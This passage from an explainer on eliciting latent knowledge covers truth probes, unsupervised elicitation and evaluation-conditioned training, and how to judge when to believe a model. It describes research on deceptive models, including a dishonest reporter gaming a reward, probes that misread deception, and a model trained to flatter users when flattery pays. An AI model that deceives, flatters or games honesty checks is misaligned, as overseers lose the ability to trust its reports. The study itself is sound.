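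Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on camera. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the worlds that fit the video. ARC was looking for methods that work even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show that a method could fail but not how often it would.

### How to train a truth probe

The best-studied way to look inside a model is a truth probe, a classifier like the one that filtered training text by a model's internal activity. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained theirs as follows:

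1. They took 800 true and 800 false statements on simple factual subjects.
2. They ran each statement through a model and recorded its internal activity at the last token, which is a list of thousands of numbers.
3. They fitted a weight for each number so that the weighted sum was high for true statements and low for false ones.

For a new statement with activity x₁ to xₙ, the probe computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

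where the w's are the fitted weights and b is a constant. A higher score means that the statement looks more like the true examples.

A probe doesn't depend on the model's output, so it might recover a claim that training has taught the model not to make. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, using 300 answers in each character's voice. The model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But the probe's scores for false beliefs from the character's time, such as the claim that a substance called the aether carries light, moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs only 14% of the time.

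More thorough training also changed the internal activity. A method that trains a model on a character's whole outlook moved the scores 12% of the way, and the model then defended the old beliefs 62% of the time. Training on bad medical advice moved the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities, an unrelated subject, 28% of the way. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models and then applied truth probes, which often rated the implanted falsehoods as true on multiple-choice statements. A probe can therefore reveal knowledge that a model's answers omit, unless training has overwritten it.

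### Do truth probes measure truth or familiarity?

The historical statements also help show what a probe measures. For each historical figure, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote statements that differ in whether they are true and whether people of the time would have accepted them. The table gives the average probe scores.

| Statements | Average score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | +0.41 |
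| False, but accepted at the time | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −0.97 |

The falsehoods that people once accepted scored slightly lower on the truth probe than the other falsehoods. They should have scored higher if the probe measured only whether people had once written a statement down as fact. Another probe told the two kinds of falsehood apart with 95% accuracy, using almost entirely different information from the truth probe. The model's activity therefore reflects what people of the time believed, but the truth probe hardly responds to that information.

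The experimenters also included truths that people of the time would have rejected, such as the germ theory of disease for someone who lived before the 1850s. These scored 0.24 below the truths that people accepted, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results show that the probe isn't measuring the crudest kind of familiarity, but it could still be measuring agreement with modern opinion. Today's textbooks contain every true statement in the set and reject the aether, so a probe that measured agreement with those textbooks would give much the same scores. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. To separate truth from modern opinion, experimenters would need true statements that the model's training text omits or contradicts.

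In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested familiarity more directly by changing how statements look without changing what they mean. They added typos, translated statements into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda. They also negated some statements and reversed their labels. They measured familiarity by perplexity and trained new probes on each altered set, for a total of more than 2,000 probes across ten models.

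The probes for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time on the simplest statements in their original wording. That figure fell as perplexity rose. The same decline appeared in every dataset and model family tested, and even for questions that the model answered correctly. The probes thus became worse at telling true statements from false ones when the wording was unfamiliar, and a check on novel claims needs to make that distinction. This measure can't show whether the probes tended to call oddly worded statements false. The experiment also used known facts in strange wording, and the probes might behave differently on a discovery in plain wording.

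Dies and colleagues tested how unfamiliar premises affect whether models accept known truths. They gave 21 models 100 statements about places, then asked them about facts concerning real cities. When the statements described invented places, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", the typical model stopped accepting 51% to 53% of the facts it had previously accepted. When the places came from well-known fiction, it stopped accepting 17% to 27%.

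They then ran a matching experiment with probes, which they retrained with the made-up statements labeled as true. With the typical probe, fewer than 2% of the true facts about cities were no longer classified as true, and fewer than 8% in the worst of three subjects. A probe can therefore still separate true statements from false ones after some mislabeling. But the prompts had changed what the model read, while the retraining changed only the classifier and left the model's activity as it was, so the result doesn't show that the model's activity, or its internal sense of truth, would stay the same after a strange prompt.

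An exploratory analysis of the withdrawn facts is more relevant to discoveries. Rare or obscure concepts were a recurring theme among these facts in 15 of the 21 models, and technical terms were in 12. Little-known truths may therefore be the most likely to be withdrawn, although the experiment varied the familiarity of the premises, not of the facts.

### The same ambiguity inside the probe

A probe needs labeled examples, so it can go wrong in the same way as ARC's reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models in a game that sometimes calls for deception. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on truthful answers may learn to detect either one. If it learned to detect the answer the model is about to give, its readings will be backward when the model deceives. The paper recommends training probes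 on both truthful and deceptive answers.

That works in a game because the developers know the truth throughout. To separate truth from human belief in the same way outside a game, they would need correctly labeled examples that people get wrong. Some could come from scientific disputes that were settled after the model's training text ends.

Other methods use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and that the model finds easy to predict from the rest. One test was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, which pretrained models do much better than people. The method brought out more of this ability than either human-labeled examples or a company's usual further training. This is good evidence that human labels can hold a model back. But the method did no better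 than chance when the "better" of two poems was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality.

The danger is that such a search will settle on something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, attaches "yes" and then "no" to the same question and trains a probe to make

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

as small as possible, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it gives to the two versions. A probe that gives 95% and 5% scores 0.0025, while one that gives 50% to both scores 0.25. The formula rewards confidence and consistency, so a probe that detects what most people believe can do as well as one that detects what is true.

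Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this method and several others on harder data. In one dataset, a fictional character endorsed a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, and the methods became less accurate at identifying the correct one. In another, statements varied independently in accuracy and political leaning, and most methods sorted them by leaning even when prompted about accuracy. Training on easy, correctly labeled questions was also unreliable, and combining it with the unsupervised methods only partly solved the problem.

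### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Another proposal keeps the flawed feedback but tells the model about the flaws. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (August 2026) attached a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they later used the model, they described a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping it would adjust its answers accordingly.

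In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political answers with a progressive or conservative slant, labeled each answer with its slant, and then asked for answers under the label "unbiased". In the other, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and a reward of s for agreeing, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The label in this experiment described how easily the evaluator could be flattered.

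If every value of s is equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it. A model that doesn't know s earns just as much by always agreeing as by being honest. With the label, the model can learn to agree when s is above 1 and to correct the user when s is below 1. Harris and colleagues then tested this model with a label that described an evaluator immune to flattery, with s at 0.

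| Training | Even-handed political answers | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions helped in both experiments, and the shuffled descriptions show that extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. The results for sums are averages over nine runs, and in three of them the model kept its habit of agreeing. In the political experiment, the model trained with correct descriptions was still less even-handed than before any training, so the descriptions removed only part of the bias from the slanted data.

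Harris and colleagues present the method as a possible way to elicit latent knowledge, but their experiments are easier than the diamond problem in two ways. The developers knew exactly what was wrong with the evaluator and could describe it. Training also included many examples with s below 1, in which the correct answer earned more reward than flattery. When evaluators wrongly reject a discovery, nobody can say which of their beliefs is false, and no training example rewards the correct answer.

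A developer could describe to the model an evaluator who knows everything. The model might then report what it knows, or it might give the answer that people would expect from such an evaluator, and both behaviors would fit the training data equally well. A harder test would train a model with evaluators whose knowledge stops at various stated dates, then describe to it an evaluator whose knowledge extends past those dates. The developer could count how often the model gave correct answers that all the training evaluators would have rejected.

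### Confident answers that nobody can check

Even if one of these methods gets a model to report its own conclusions whatever people believe, its honest answers could still be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a soccer referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. When the linesmen correctly report that a goal was onside, the referee rules it offside in good faith.

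A model with an accurate picture of the world can make honest mistakes too. If it assigns probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% to four explanations of a disease, the honest answer is the one at 30%, which has a 70% chance of being wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest answers are always true if the agent is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. But on an open scientific question, that information may not exist yet, so a developer should ask for the probability as well as the answer.

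The stated probability may not be reliable. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. A good method would give high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the political statements, but none of the methods they tested did this reliably. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes that could only label statements true or false often gave one of those labels, with high confidence, to statements that were neither. Probes with a third category for such statements did much better.

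Even if a model is usually right, many of its contradictions will be wrong when it contradicts well-informed people. Suppose the evaluators are wrong on 5% of questions. The model contradicts them on 60% of those questions, each time with the correct answer, and on 3% of the questions they have right. Out of 10,000 questions, it will correctly contradict them on 300 and wrongly contradict them on 285, so 51% of its contradictions will be correct. If the evaluators are wrong on only 1% of questions, that share falls to 17%.

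### What would justify believing the model

To use this calculation for a real model, a developer needs to measure the two rates at which the model contradicts people. The developer could plant subtle bugs in code, or stage thefts that the camera misses, without telling the evaluators who grade the model. The test should also include many questions on which the evaluators are right, because otherwise a model that constantly contradicted them would look accurate.

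A good result would show that the model doesn't merely simulate those evaluators. But the model might instead simulate the developers who planted the bugs, and it would then fail on anything they could not find either. The theorem implies that no such test can rule this out, however many questions it contains. The measured rates are therefore most trustworthy for questions that resemble the planted ones.

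Probes can add some evidence that the model is honest. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a statement's probe score partly predicted whether the model would defend it, and they recommend using probes and challenges together because either can mislead alone. If the model asserts a surprising claim and defends it under challenge, and the probe also scores the claim as true, the model probably isn't just role-playing. The claim could still be wrong, since the probe and the answer both depend on what the same model has learned.

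Better evidence comes from consequences that people can observe. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle used a telescope to find it within about one degree of the calculated position, so nobody had to trust the astronomers' reasoning to accept their prediction.

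Like Mendeleev's prediction about gallium, this one was risky. If the theory had been false and its predicted position had been a random spot along the path that the planets follow, an unknown planet would have been within a degree of that spot about one time in 180. A true theory with accurate calculations would almost always have succeeded, so the likelihood ratio is about 180, which would raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 65%.

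A developer can ask a model for the same kind of evidence. If the model reports that the diamond is gone, someone can touch the pedestal to check. If it reports a new cause of a disease, it can name a measurement that would come out differently under the accepted account. In the example where the claim has a 51% chance of being true, passing a check with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise that chance to 89%. If the claim has no consequence that anyone can observe yet, the developer has only the model's record on planted questions, and should treat the claim as no more likely to be true than false until a test becomes possible.
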